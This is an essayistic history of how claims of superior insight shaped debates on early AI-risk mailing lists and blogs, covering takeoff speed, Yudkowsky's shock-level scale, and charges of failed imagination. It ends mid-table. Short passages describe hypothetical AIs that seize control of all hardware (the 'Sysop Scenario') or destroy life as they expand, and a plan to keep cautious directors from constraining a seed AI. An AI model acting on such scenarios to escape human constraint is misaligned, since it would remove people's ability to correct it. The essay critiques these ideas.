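# How Claims of Superior Insight Shaped Disagreement in Early AI Risk Communities

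## The forums and what they argued about

Between the mid-1990s and about 2012, people on a handful of mailing lists and blogs argued about what would happen if someone built a machine more intelligent than any human. They discussed many ideas that AI safety researchers still discuss today. The participants were programmers, students, philosophers, one or two economists and many enthusiasts. Nobody had built anything close to a machine that intelligent, so no experiment could settle their disputes. They reasoned from analogy, economic history, evolution and what they knew about writing software.

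Under those conditions, people start to wonder why others disagree with them. A common answer in these forums was that the other side could not yet see, imagine or understand something. That answer is a claim of superior insight. It explains the disagreement, and it may accompany an argument on the point at issue or replace one. Suppose one person writes that an intelligent machine could redesign itself in a week, and another objects that new computer chips take months to make. The first person could answer the objection by saying that the machine could rent chips that already exist. Replying "You aren't used to thinking about superintelligence yet" would only explain why the other person objected. That explanation may be correct, since newcomers do lack background, but a group that relies on it can lose track of whether anyone answered the objection. Did these habits help the participants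 find their mistakes about AI, or did they get in the way?

### From the Extropians list to LessWrong

The earliest forum belonged to the Extropians, a 1990s movement of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to escape limits such as ageing and death) with strong libertarian leanings. Perry Metzger started their mailing list in 1991, as Max More, the movement's leading figure, confirmed in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation* (2001). More told The Observer for its cover story of 26 March 1995 that when he was young he couldn't talk to people about the things that interested him: "They thought I was too weird." A movement whose leading figure had that experience had some reason to expect that outsiders wouldn't follow its thinking.

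*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a searchable archive, originally covered 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 messages a day. Traffic had once been lighter, with 24 messages between 23 May and 3 June 1994, according to a bulletin that Wilson (1994) forwarded to another list.

In April 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then nineteen, set up a smaller list for people who wanted to act. He wrote in *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999) that Extropians had complained that their list had too little on what to do now, too many poor posts, and nobody talking there with the resources to do anything. The Singularitarian list existed to bring about the Singularity, the point at which intelligence greater than human begins to drive events, "as fast as possible". Yudkowsky approved each member himself, looking for "time, brains, influence, or money".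 He admitted that the standards weren't fair. He thought brains were in oversupply, so he expected to relax the dedication requirement for "any random millionaire" with a slight interest. Members who fell short could expect removal and a "gentle referral" back to the Extropians.

This list appears to date from 11 April 1999. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives 11 March, and a line in Yudkowsky's charter reads "Sunday, March 11th", but 11 March was a Thursday that year and 11 April was a Sunday. The announcement, sent on 5 April, also included a request not to post before 11 April.

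SL4 came next, and its first email was sent on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines. The name stands for Shock Level Four, the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how radical a future technology a person can consider without shock. In the spring of 2001 its members were discussing an open-source AI project, public reactions to the Singularity and how to handle the press, as Arctic Fox told the Extropians in *Re: [isml] Making HAL Your Pal* (2001). SL4 was much smaller than the Extropians list and more tightly run. Judging by the file number of a post by Riikonen (2009), it received nearly 20,000 messages in nine years, or about six a day. Yudkowsky, in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002), described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and its moderation later led to bans and complaints.

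On 27 July 2000, less than six months after SL4's first message, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Timelines quotes the nonprofit's stated purpose from its tax form: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2013. Yudkowsky now worked for an organisation whose purpose assumed that his papers were broadly right. He also ran the list where members discussed those papers, so critics there were arguing with their host, though this doesn't show that he was wrong.

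*History of Less Wrong*, a wiki account by Deku-shrub, describes Yudkowsky's annoyance and disappointment that people on SL4, the mailing list he hosted, did not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. He then went mostly quiet to work on AI safety, made less progress than he wanted, and decided to teach the underlying reasoning skills to a wider public. (The wiki's date for SL4's creation, "around 2001", is too late, because Greg A, in *Re: [SL4] washington post article* (2000), was replying to a message sent to the list on 12 March 2000.) If the account is accurate, the next two forums grew out of his judgement of other people's reasoning. The result was still constructive, because he explained the basics at length in public, where anyone could dispute them.

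The economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human judgement, in November 2006. An early snapshot listed 21 contributors, according to Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community*, including Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and several veterans of the older lists. Yudkowsky's posts there became the initial material for LessWrong, a community blog that launched in a test version on 26 February 2009 and let users post from 5 March. Readers could vote posts and comments up or down, as on the discussion site Reddit. At its peak the site had more than 15,000 page views a day, according to Deku-shrub, and activity was highest between 2011 and 2013.

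The same few people appear in many of the forums. Hanson, at George Mason University, doubted that one project could race ahead of the rest of the world. Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005, took many of these questions into academic philosophy. Ben Goertzel was building an AI system called Webmind at the company Intelligenesis. He was posting on SL4 by 1 October 2000, as we know from a message of his that Atkins forwarded the next day in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat* (2000). Goertzel later served as the Singularity Institute's director of research. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher with a background in cognitive science, criticized Yudkowsky on SL4. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word "Singularity" to a mass readership with a 2005 book, though he used it to mean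 a period of extremely rapid technological change in general.

### How fast, and how safe

Two questions divided these people more than any others. One was how fast AI would go from roughly human-level to far superhuman, a transition they called takeoff. A hard takeoff takes days or weeks and happens inside one project. For example, a laboratory's program might go from matching the laboratory's engineers to surpassing every scientist alive within a month, without the rest of the world noticing. A soft takeoff takes years and spreads across society. Many firms have AI systems that get a little better each year, and prices, jobs and laws shift as the systems improve.

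The case for a hard takeoff usually started from the seed AI, a program meant to improve its own design repeatedly until it surpasses humans. In a notice that the Foresight Institute published in 2000, Yudkowsky described such a program as one "that can understand and rewrite its own source code". If the program made its own reasoning twice as fast, it could use the faster version to look for the next improvement, and so on. Progress would keep accelerating if each improvement were only slightly harder to find than the one before, but nobody could measure how quickly the difficulty would grow. If it grew quickly, the program would stall, or it would need so much from outside (chips, data, other people's inventions) that it could move no faster than the economy around it. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over this on Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008, and their exchange later became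 a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

The other question was whether a powerful AI would be safe by default. Friendly AI was the early name for an AI whose goals are reliably good for people, and researchers now call the problem of building one "alignment." If asked to end the pain of the patients in a hospital, a Friendly AI would treat them, while an AI with a cruder goal might end the pain by keeping them all unconscious.

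One reason to expect a good outcome without special effort was the hope that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right, wherever it began. Yudkowsky expressed this idea in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, a message of 25 March 1999 in a discussion of which people it would be dangerous to upload, that is, to copy into a computer. He counted himself and a correspondent among the safe ones, writing that neither would do anything irrevocable before they were intelligent enough to reach "the same truth no matter what ideas we started out with". He also acknowledged that superintelligent minds might stay "sensitive to the initial conditions", in which case a mind that starts with bad goals would keep them, however intelligent it became. He made a small claim of superior insight as well, adding that nobody should trust the two of them less "for having figured this out ahead of the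 crowd".

The answers matter most in combination. Somebody who expects a hard takeoff and safety by default should hurry to build a superintelligence, because people it could have saved will die each day it is delayed. That is roughly the spirit of the Singularitarian charter. Somebody who expects a hard takeoff without safety by default should be very frightened, because there might be no chance to correct the first serious mistake. A soft takeoff leaves more time to notice and repair a faulty system, though people would still have to do that work.

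Some participants doubted whether anyone could reason about posthuman minds at all. During a debate on the Extropians list in September 1998, collected in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* on Hanson's website, the programmer Hal Finney discussed the popular analogy that humans are to posthumans as insects are to humans. He pointed out that if it holds, people have as little hope of understanding a posthuman as an insect has of understanding human society. He found the analogy attractive but then had second thoughts about it. Taken literally, it is a problem for everyone, since an optimist who uses it to dismiss a worry about AI also gives up the grounds for optimism.

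### Three ways of claiming to see further

People in these debates claimed superior insight in three main ways. The most formal was to rank people by what shocked them, as on the scale that gave SL4 its name. Another was to accuse opponents of lacking imagination, on the view that anyone who expected a slow takeoff had failed to picture what a mind a thousand times faster than theirs could do in an afternoon. The third was to count an objection only if the person making it had done the reading and used the group's own terms.

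A critic accused of being shocked can get used to the ideas, and one who doesn't know the vocabulary can learn it, but it is hard to know what a critic accused of lacking imagination should do next, other than agree. The demand for vocabulary is the easiest of the three to defend. When Yudkowsky warned newcomers, in an open invitation to SL4's first chat, that the list preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics", he was asking for the background expected in any specialist seminar. But a critic who thinks one of the basics is false looks just like a beginner to the regulars.

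### What error-correction would look like

Error-correction here means that someone finds a mistaken belief and the people who hold it change their minds, whether because of critics, evidence or their own reflection. Readers of an old mailing list can't observe this directly, but they can look for four signs of it.

One test of a forum is whether people answer objections on the merits. A reply can do this and still include a remark about the critic's limitations, as long as an argument remains once the remark is removed. The Singularitarian charter had a procedure for raising such objections. A member could tag a message as an objection to a "rational error", and Yudkowsky asked that it begin with the name of the logical flaw. He encouraged bystanders to say who was right, so that the correct party could stop arguing without appearing to concede. But for opinion articles he allowed only one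 response and one answer from the author, after which the critic had to go elsewhere or wait a week and write a full counter-article. Members who wanted to know who had "won" could call a vote. These limits would have kept the list readable, but they would also have ended most disagreements before anyone had fully worked through them. A vote would have been weak evidence about who was right, because Yudkowsky had selected the members partly for their dedication.

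Another sign is that people change their stated views. Showing this takes two conflicting, dated statements and ideally a record of what happened between them, since it matters for judging the forum whether critics persuaded the person or the person worked it out alone. A third sign is that people make predictions others can check, with a date and an observable event. "AI will transform everything" doesn't qualify because it can't be proved wrong. A fourth is that people who know the subject and disagree with the majority keep posting. If they leave, the remaining members may still think the forum is rigorous.

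### What the archives hold and what they miss

Most of the evidence is text that the participants wrote at the time, which is a great advantage over memoirs, but the coverage is patchy. Subscribers to the Extropians list had agreed to keep the early discussions private, and the public archive begins only in 1996. Even Brian Atkins, by then director of the Singularity Institute, had trouble getting a full copy. In *Re: Looking for an archive* (2001), he turned down a member's personal copy and asked for something relatively complete that went back through all of 1996. The member's copy covered about four months, and he had cut it from 2,000 or 3,000 messages to the 1,000 he thought significant. The list later moved to a new platform, and a reader of *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* put the gap between the old archive and the new one at about a year and a half.

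SL4's archive is in better shape but tedious to use. In *SL4 in more legible format* (2021), Ngo offered to pay for a readable copy. One volunteer joined all the messages into a single 128-megabyte file, which crashed a web browser. Few people can have read all of it, so most accounts of SL4, hostile or friendly, probably rest on threads that somebody remembered and linked to.

Much of the talk never reached an archive. Members of the Singularitarian list had to treat any post not marked "public" as semi-confidential. SL4 also had a chat room where, according to its page, a dozen or more people were always present. The page described the room as less formal than the list and "sometimes newbie-friendly". A newcomer who got a dismissive answer on the list may have got a patient one in the chat, or the other way round.

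People who left without explanation are the hardest to trace. Metzger, who founded the Extropians list, was once among its most prolific posters. More wrote that he "eventually went cold turkey" and, as far as More could tell, went on to make plenty of money. That is a friend's guess about one well-known member, and for most of the list's 2,000 authors we don't have even a guess. In the archive, someone who quit in disgust at an argument looks the same as someone who had a baby or changed email address.

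## The scale of future shock levels

The American writer Alvin Toffler popularized the phrase "future shock" with his 1970 book of that name. He argued that society was moving from an industrial to a "super-industrial" stage so quickly that people would suffer "shattering stress and disorientation", as Hughes (2011) recounts in *How shocked will you be by the future?* He blamed most social problems on future shock. The book sold at least six million copies, according to Gioia's *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*.

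Toffler used "future shock" to mean an affliction of whole societies living through rapid change. In 1999 Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase to describe one person's reaction to hearing about a technology that might not exist yet. Hughes writes that Yudkowsky had talked with many kinds of futurists and noticed that an idea could be too "far out" for one group and unremarkable to another. Yudkowsky's short web page *Future Shock Levels* set out five levels, each with its typical technologies and people.

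| Level | What a person at this level can consider calmly | Who is usually there |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The technology of everyday life | The average person, including most journalists and politicians |
| SL1 | The frontier of 1990s technology, such as virtual reality, and living to a hundred | Scientists, programmers, early adopters |
| SL2 | Medicine that abolishes death from ageing, travel between planets, major genetic engineering | Science fiction fans |
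| SL3 | Nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), human-level AI, uploading | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| SL4 | The Singularity, minds far beyond the human, the end of life as we know it | Singularitarians and hardly anyone else |

The list of technologies worked as a reading guide, and the right-hand column let readers find their own group and see who ranked above it.

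### A guide to explaining strange ideas

Yudkowsky designed the scale for people who wanted to explain such ideas to others. On his web page, he advised them to go one level above what the listener found comfortable, or two at most. Somebody still uneasy about virtual reality could safely hear about medical immortality, but nanotechnology or uploading would frighten them, even if they believed it.

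Yudkowsky (1999) turned this advice into a publishing policy in *The Plan to Singularity*, a long strategy document for building a superhuman AI by 2010, or preferably 2005. The plan depended on recruiting supporters. He guessed that it took at least 1,000 readers to produce one helpful Singularitarian, and that an audience already at SL2 or SL3 would produce about ten times as many. He therefore suggested starting with places like the technology site Slashdot and the science fiction magazine Analog.

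The general rule was to avoid jumps of more than two levels. An introductory article for SL1 or SL2 readers could include nanotechnology and AI, but should leave out "Powers" (godlike superintelligences) and the feedback by which AI would speed up its own improvement. Writers should save vivid descriptions of SL4 material for audiences at SL2 and above. Yudkowsky admitted that there was little to say about the Singularity below SL3, so the general public might eventually have to put up with a jump of three levels. He also warned that future shock strengthens every reaction, good or bad.

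Yudkowsky worried about whether it was honest to leave things out. Under a rule he called "Invariance under the whole story", a writer could do so if the logic and the emotions stayed the same once the reader learned the rest. A writer could say vaguely that greater-than-human minds would help people, and let each reader picture whatever they could imagine. But Yudkowsky could not describe a team of enhanced humans making scientific discoveries, because he instead expected Powers to rewrite the Solar System at the molecular level, and a reader who found this out later would rightly feel deceived.

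The rule forbade lying, but it let writers leave out the part of the plan that people were most likely to object to. A reader who was picturing better medicine had no chance to object to someone dismantling the planets. Teachers can reasonably leave quantum mechanics out of lessons for ten-year-olds because physicists have already checked it, but hardly anyone had checked Yudkowsky's plan. The people he expected to frighten were among those who might have found something wrong with it.

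The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promoted nanotechnology, recommended the scale to its readers and asked which level they could face with "calm acceptance". It called the scale "a key tool of memetic engineering", the craft of wording ideas so that they spread. The institute said it was not endorsing any particular level as "correct", but it also described careful wording as one way to "move people up the scale" and proposed rewording Level 4 to make it friendlier to newcomers. It is hard to see why anyone should want to move people up if no level is correct.

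The notice also included a test, by which readers had probably picked the right level if the lower ones seemed boring and the higher ones looked "flaky". But calling an idea "flaky" is a judgement about whether it is sound, and a person can make that judgement without being upset by the idea. The test therefore mixed up what people could bear to think about with what they thought was true.

### Comfort, fascination and rank

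In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky stated that the scale measured the technology a person was comfortable with, not the highest level they had heard of. Presumably some people were already confusing the two. Comfort also differs from fascination and belief. A priest may know a great deal about uploading and find it horrifying, a teenager may be thrilled by it without expecting it to happen, and a neuroscientist may discuss it calmly while being certain that it can't be done. Only the neuroscientist has reached SL3 on the original definition, which doesn't require believing that the technology is possible.

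The confusion came up on the Extropians list in October 2000, when Alex Future Bokov suggested that New Agers and Extropians might both score high on the scale, but that Extropians kept their fanciful thinking in check with critical thinking. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the levels to show what a person "could take in stride", and that merely knowing about a technology didn't count. By that standard he put New Agers at around "SL -3", since "they can still be impressed by pyramids". But he conceded that nearly everyone now used the levels to describe what fascinated people. He was inclined to accept that usage and thought he should probably revise his page to match someday.

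Even the scale's author used the levels a little loosely. He gave galactic exploration as an example of SL2, though his web page had listed only travel between planets for that level. His joke about pyramids is funny only if a low number is embarrassing, so he was using the scale as a rank too, at least in fun.

Yudkowsky had seen this danger in other people's scales. In December 1998, in an argument about the writer Robert Anton Wilson's theory of ascending levels of consciousness, he wrote that such schemes set off his "bogosity detectors". He knew in advance that the "good guys" would be at level eight and the "bad guys" at level one. His opponent, a Paul Hughes who may have written the 2011 article, asked in reply whether Yudkowsky was no more conscious than an insect. Within about a year, Yudkowsky had published his own scale with Singularitarians alone at the top. He could have answered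 that his scale was about a reaction, while Wilson's was about wisdom. That difference is real, but it disappears if people treat a calm reaction as a kind of wisdom.

Yudkowsky came close to doing that himself when he considered who should govern a future Singularity Institute. His plan included a "nightmare scenario" in which the seed AI is nearly ready to run and the board consists of funders who "never really adjusted, emotionally, to the concept". They lose their nerve and may even demand "unworkable Asimov Laws", after the rules in Isaac Asimov's stories that forbid robots to harm people. Yudkowsky wanted directors mature enough to take necessary risks, which for him included not meddling with the seed AI.

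He had reason to worry, since frightened people do make bad decisions, and a few crude rules probably would not have made such a machine safe. But a director might also be frightened because she had noticed a flaw in the design. She would look just like a director who hadn't got used to the idea, and a board chosen for its composure would be less likely to include her. Shock levels can help a speaker decide how to begin a conversation, but they are much less useful for deciding whose warnings to take seriously.

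The name of the SL4 list made it easier to read the scale as a ranking. A name like "Superintelligence" would have described only the list's topic. To anyone who knew the scale, "SL4" described the topic and also placed members at the top level. On that reading, any outside critic ranked below them, and a member who became more doubtful about the Singularity would appear to be moving down. The name doesn't prove that members thought this way.

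### De Blanc's puzzle

Peter de Blanc's *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* showed how widely people had come to read the levels as a ranking. He wrote the post for his own blog and republished it on LessWrong at Michael Vassar's request. He said that people at higher levels believe in more radical technologies, that others in the community regard their views as "more correct", and that people tend to move up the levels as they read and think more about the future. He thought all this was true and saw it as evidence of "human insanity".

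His reasoning rests on a rule of probability. A rational person can't expect their own estimate to go up on average, because if they did, they should raise it now. Suppose I think there is a 20% chance that nanotechnology will arrive this century, and one chance in four that a book I am about to read will raise my estimate to 50%. Then I must also expect my estimate to fall to 10% if the book doesn't convince me, because a quarter of 50% plus three quarters of 10% is 20%. Over the years, a rational person's estimates should therefore look like a random walk with no predictable trend, but shock levels mostly go up.

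De Blanc suspected that people picture one future, the one that seems most likely, when they should be spreading their bets over many. He took four possible technologies: molecular manufacturing, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion. An ignorant futurist gives each a 20% chance of arriving within 100 years. A better-informed one gives molecular manufacturing 70%, faster-than-light travel 8%, and the other two 1% each. Adding up the chances gives the number of technologies that each should expect on average:

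- ignorant: 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.8
- informed: 0.70 + 0.08 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.8

Suppose an ignorant futurist and an informed one expect equally radical futures. If each imagines only what they consider more likely than not, they treat every chance below 50% as zero. The ignorant futurist then predicts no new technologies, and the informed one predicts molecular manufacturing. The scale puts the first at shock level 0 and the second at shock level 3, when the real difference is that the second knows which technology to expect.

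A commenter worked out the odds in more detail, treating the four technologies as independent. The ignorant futurist has about a 41% chance of seeing none of them, 41% of seeing one, 15% of seeing two, and a little over 2% of seeing more. The informed futurist's figures for the same outcomes are 27%, 66%, 7% and about 0.1%. By this measure, the ignorant futurist, who is at "shock level 0", takes the wildest futures more seriously, giving roughly an 18% chance to a world with two or more of the technologies, compared with the informed futurist's 7%.

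De Blanc chose his numbers so that the totals would match, but real learning can change the total. Someone who studies physics may discover that more is possible than they thought, or less. The rule about expected estimates also applies only to what a person expects before learning anything, so a thousand people who read the same surprising book can all change their estimates in the same direction. De Blanc made an exception for SL4, because it concerns the consequences of a single technology, superhuman intelligence, and his explanation depends on adding up several. That exception covers most of what people argued about on the SL4 list. Still, rounding can mislead people about one technology as well. Two people who give superhuman AI a 45% and a 55% chance have almost the same opinion, but if each pictures only the likelier outcome, they will seem to expect very different futures.

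### What the commenters answered

Several commenters disputed the premise that shock levels measure belief. One compared them to a fear of heights. Someone who stands in front of a cliff every day for a month can rationally predict that they'll be less afraid at the end, because their beliefs about the cliff needn't change. A former Singularitarian made the same point from experience, saying he was comfortable discussing any scenario, however wild, without expecting it to happen. This reply succeeds on Yudkowsky's original definition and resolves the puzzle. But if shock levels only track emotion, a high one is no evidence that a person is right about AI.

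The same commenter accepted de Blanc's definition for the sake of argument and asked who considers the higher levels more correct. People at higher levels do. Alice, at SL4, thinks Bob becomes more correct as he moves up from SL0, while Bob thinks Alice becomes more correct as she moves down. The commenter noted that people move in both directions, as his own case showed, and counting steps can't show whether Alice or Bob is right. De Blanc had said at the top of the post that he had left a "mind projection fallacy" in it for readers to find (treating a feature of one's own mind as a feature of the world). He may have meant the unqualified "more correct". Another commenter wondered how many people had read that announcement, and one admitted skipping it.

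A third reply was that Alice can foresee Bob's revisions without either of them being irrational. If Alice knows things that Bob doesn't, she can predict how his beliefs will change as he learns them, but he can't. This is correct, but it assumes that Bob has never heard of Alice. Once he learns that well-informed people tend to end up at SL4, he has some reason to move towards their view before hearing their arguments. How strong that reason is depends on whether he should trust their judgement.

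Commenters also offered rival explanations of why levels rise. One pointed out that most people have never considered the technologies they are supposedly rounding down to zero, so they have no 20% estimate to round. For SL0, this seems more plausible than de Blanc's account, since people at that level mostly haven't thought about molecular manufacturing at all. Another suggested that levels ratchet upward because nobody ever discovers that something people are already doing is impossible. But a rational forecaster would allow for that in advance, and would also lower the odds of technologies that kept failing to appear. De Blanc got some support from a commenter who observed that programmers with decades of experience still underestimate how long a program will take, so their estimates rise predictably over each project.

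The others in this exchange argued with de Blanc's premise and explanation and worked through his numbers. Nobody dismissed him as too shocked to understand the subject, although the scale they were discussing could have been used that way.

Yudkowsky returned to shock in *Eutopia is Scary* (January 2009), where he argued that a truly better future would disturb us, much as the present would amaze, disgust and frighten Benjamin Franklin. As an exercise, he had invented a fictional world and filled it with arguably good ideas that offended him, such as getting rid of science textbooks and making it socially unacceptable to discuss science in public. After a while he began to think that abolishing textbooks might really be a good idea. He had got used to the idea without any new evidence that it would work. But he also wrote that "I shock you therefore I'm right" was "one of the most annoying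 of all non-sequiturs", because most possible changes make things worse and only a few discomforts come from things getting better.

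## Charges of failed imagination and the private vocabulary

Shock levels were a way to rank people before an argument began. During an argument, members of these forums had other ways to explain why a critic disagreed. They might say that he rejected an idea because it sounded absurd, that he assumed an AI would think like a human, or that he lacked the background to follow the argument. People do make these mistakes, so the explanation was often a reasonable guess, but a critic who found an idea absurd could still be right that it was false.

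### Absurdity and imagination

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), described two ways experts go wrong about technology. In a failure of nerve, the facts are available but the expert won't face them. The astronomer Simon Newcomb "proved" that flight was impossible after others had already published the basic facts of aeronautics. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital one that nobody has discovered yet. The philosopher Auguste Comte declared in 1835 that we could never learn the chemistry of the stars, but the spectroscope later revealed it. Clarke thought this kind of failure "less blameworthy", since no one could have imagined the spectroscope. He also thought that too much knowledge could get in the way, and his famous law holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist who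 calls something impossible is very probably wrong.

On Clarke's definition, people can recognise a failure of imagination only afterwards, because someone who accuses a living opponent of it doesn't have the missing fact either. But Clarke also used the phrase more loosely. In a talk from around 1970, he applied it to a chief engineer of the British post office who saw no need for telephones because Britain had plenty of messenger boys. The telephone already existed, but the engineer couldn't see what else it would change. This looser sense is closer to what people on the lists meant. They knew Clarke's work. In *A Wicked Remark from Arthur C. Clarke* (2001), for example, Jim Fehlinger told the Extropians about a magazine article on AI that he remembered Clarke publishing in the late 1960s.

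Yudkowsky accused fellow technophiles of failed imagination on 31 August 1999, in *Re: >H RE: Present dangers to transhumanism*. Some of them hoped that nanotechnology would build them a Mercedes, and he wrote that such fantasies showed "a lack of both imagination and maturity". He argued that machines able to build a car atom by atom could also build weapons, and supercomputers able to run an AI, so American life wouldn't carry on as before with better cars. The argument doesn't depend on the insult, and an enthusiast could have tried to answer it.

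Yudkowsky was more patient with Hal Finney in the same message. Finney had passed on Hanson's point that nobody knows whether it is easier to get from an IQ of 400 to 800 than from 200 to 400. Yudkowsky replied that some guesses about uncharted territory are still better than others. He saw no reason to expect a difficulty that would hold back a computer with a million times the raw power of a human brain.

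In March 2001, the writer Charlie Stross told the Extropians that they needed critics. In his reply, *Re: ENTROPIAN ALERT!* (2001), Yudkowsky named one useful critic, Samantha Atkins, and dismissed the ones then under discussion. He wrote that asking tough, creative questions took some native intelligence and "future-shock-adaption".

Yudkowsky made the general case against dismissing predictions as absurd in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, a post of 5 September 2007. He accepted that apparent absurdity is usually a good sign that a claim is false, because most objects don't fall upward. But a helium balloon does rise, and he argued that anyone who can calculate its path should trust the calculation over the impression. He thought the impression fails altogether when the familiar patterns behind it keep changing, as they do in technology over fifty years. In 1913, prosecutors accused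 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud, partly over his "absurd" claim that the human voice would soon cross the Atlantic. Yudkowsky concluded that people who had cried "Absurd!" about the future over the last few centuries would have done better to say "I don't know."

One commenter doubted it. Yudkowsky had looked at things that seemed absurd and then happened, which the commenter called "a highly self-selected sample". A fair test would take every prediction made in 1900, including the failures. (Clarke's collection of embarrassed experts has the same weakness.) Another commenter answered with some arithmetic. Suppose that calling a prediction absurd means giving it a 1% chance, and that one in ten such predictions comes true. To score a forecaster on ten of them, multiply together the chances they gave to what actually happened. A higher score is better:

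- "Absurd", 1% each: 0.99⁹ × 0.01 ≈ 0.009
- "Unlikely", 10% each: 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039
- "I don't know", 50% each: 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

The second commenter was right that the one mistake badly hurts the scoffer's score, which would have been about four times better if the scoffer had said "unlikely". But the scoffer still beats the person who says "I don't know" by a factor of nine. That changes only if more than about 15% of the predictions that people call absurd come true, and Yudkowsky gave no count of how many do.

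His argument still supports the more modest claim that sounding absurd is some evidence against a prediction but can't justify near-certainty that it is false. A hard takeoff therefore deserved consideration, though the argument isn't evidence that one will happen. Yudkowsky himself added that "reality is not up for grabs", since no twentieth-century event had broken the law of conservation of energy as people knew it in 1850. A commenter pointed out that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, and that physicists preserved the law by counting mass as energy.

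Either side could complain of being laughed at. The New Atlantis reported that Kurzweil, at the 2009 Singularity Summit, answered critics who argued from incredulity. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson jokingly presented his own skepticism as the strange doctrine. He hoped to get a hearing for the view that superintelligent AI and eternal life within a century were "not quite so likely as commonly supposed".

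### A human in disguise

People do project human motives onto machines. Robots in films resent their masters and long for freedom. But humans have those feelings because of how they evolved, and a machine would need some other reason to have them. A warning against this projection is useful to anyone designing an AI or worrying about one.

Yudkowsky also applied the charge of failed imagination to the speed of takeoff. Atkins had objected that a fast takeoff assumed "a lot of 'friggin magic'". In *Re: making microsingularities*, a message of 28 May 2001, Yudkowsky replied that on the slow view an AI would reach human level and then stay there for fifty years. He called this "silly", which he explained was shorthand for "screamingly anthropomorphic".

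He had a good argument for part of this. In a long essay, *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he imagined combining the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the computer that beat him. This combined player could wonder how to get his queen to a certain square and examine a million moves in a fraction of a second. An AI with every human ability would also have a computer's abilities, so it would already be well above us. Anyone who imagines a robot that stays exactly as clever as a human butler has left out the abilities it would have as a computer.

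But someone could expect a slow takeoff without picturing a butler, for instance because they think improvements get harder to find. Yudkowsky had strengthened one such argument himself. In *Singularity Analysis* he called Max More's doubts about a jump from human-level to superhuman AI "the best objection raised", and added that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might mark a bottleneck that any mind would hit. He answered that genes and a self-wiring process build the brain, so our limits are weak evidence about a machine that can redesign itself. He still wrote several times that More could be right, and he allowed that an AI might stay stuck near human level for as long as ten years. When he insulted Atkins in 2001, he didn't mention these doubts.

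The charge failed in another way when Yudkowsky argued with Eugen Leitl, a regular on the Extropians list, in *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?* (9 June 2002). They were discussing Yudkowsky's "Sysop Scenario", in which an AI controls the hardware everyone lives on and blocks harmful acts. Yudkowsky had called it anthropomorphic to argue about whether an individual or a group should carry the moral system. Leitl replied that he objected to absolute enforcement, whoever did the enforcing. A person can hold that objection without assuming that the AI would behave like a human ruler. Once Leitl had restated his objection, Yudkowsky did address it, saying he saw no moral difference between physically preventing a shooting and threatening the gunman with prison, except that the threat causes more fear and pain.

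Later writers also turned this charge around. Venkatesh Rao's *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* attacks the fear of superintelligence and argues that people can discuss superintelligence in sentences that read coherently but mean nothing.

### Missing background

Yudkowsky's post *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (22 October 2007) is about the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener knows and what a speaker wants to show. He argues that our ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people who shared nearly all their knowledge, so nobody had to explain more than one new concept at a time, and that we still expect conversation to work this way. In his example, a biologist says that evolution is the simplest explanation. This carries enormous weight among scientists, but a listener without that training finds it only mildly interesting. The biologist decides that the listener is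 an idiot, and the listener decides that the biologist is arrogant.

He put the burden on the explainer, who has to start from what the audience already accepts. He also warned speakers not to hint that they have special background knowledge, because the audience will "just think you're condescending". By this standard, a speaker who thinks "they lack the background" should explain more.

Six years earlier, Yudkowsky had answered a critic with links and no argument. Fehlinger had criticized Yudkowsky's aim, in his design document *Coding a Transhuman AI*, of getting rid of human emotional weakness. Fehlinger thought this aim clashed with recent work on how human intelligence operates. In *Re: Contextualizing seed-AI proposals* (18 April 2001), Yudkowsky wrote that he could "finally, FINALLY" answer this, and posted ten links to the Singularity Institute's website. He was presumably tired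 of repeating himself, and the linked pages may have held a good answer. But Fehlinger had to work out which of the ten passages met his point, and readers who didn't follow the links saw only Yudkowsky's claim to have an answer.

The following January, in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002), a defender of the Singularity told a critic that "a dismissal in passing" was not constructive and asked for substantive arguments. The request was fair, and Fehlinger could have made the same one.

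A long inferential distance is also a reason for doubt, because each step that makes an argument harder to follow is another place where it can fail. An argument with ten independent steps, each 95% likely to be sound, has about a 60% chance of being sound as a whole. A listener who hasn't checked the steps is therefore right to withhold agreement.

Kurzweil made the charge himself when Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and a colleague disputed his forecasts. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), he wrote that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*. His evidence was that the two cited only a 2001 essay and didn't respond to the book's arguments. Readers could check this evidence, which makes the complaint better than most.

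### Powers, seeds and Friendliness

A newcomer also had to learn the words.

| Term | Meaning on the lists | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A superintelligence so far beyond us that it seems godlike | Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* |
| Blight | An AI that destroys life as it expands, perhaps only as a side effect | The hostile Power in the same novel |
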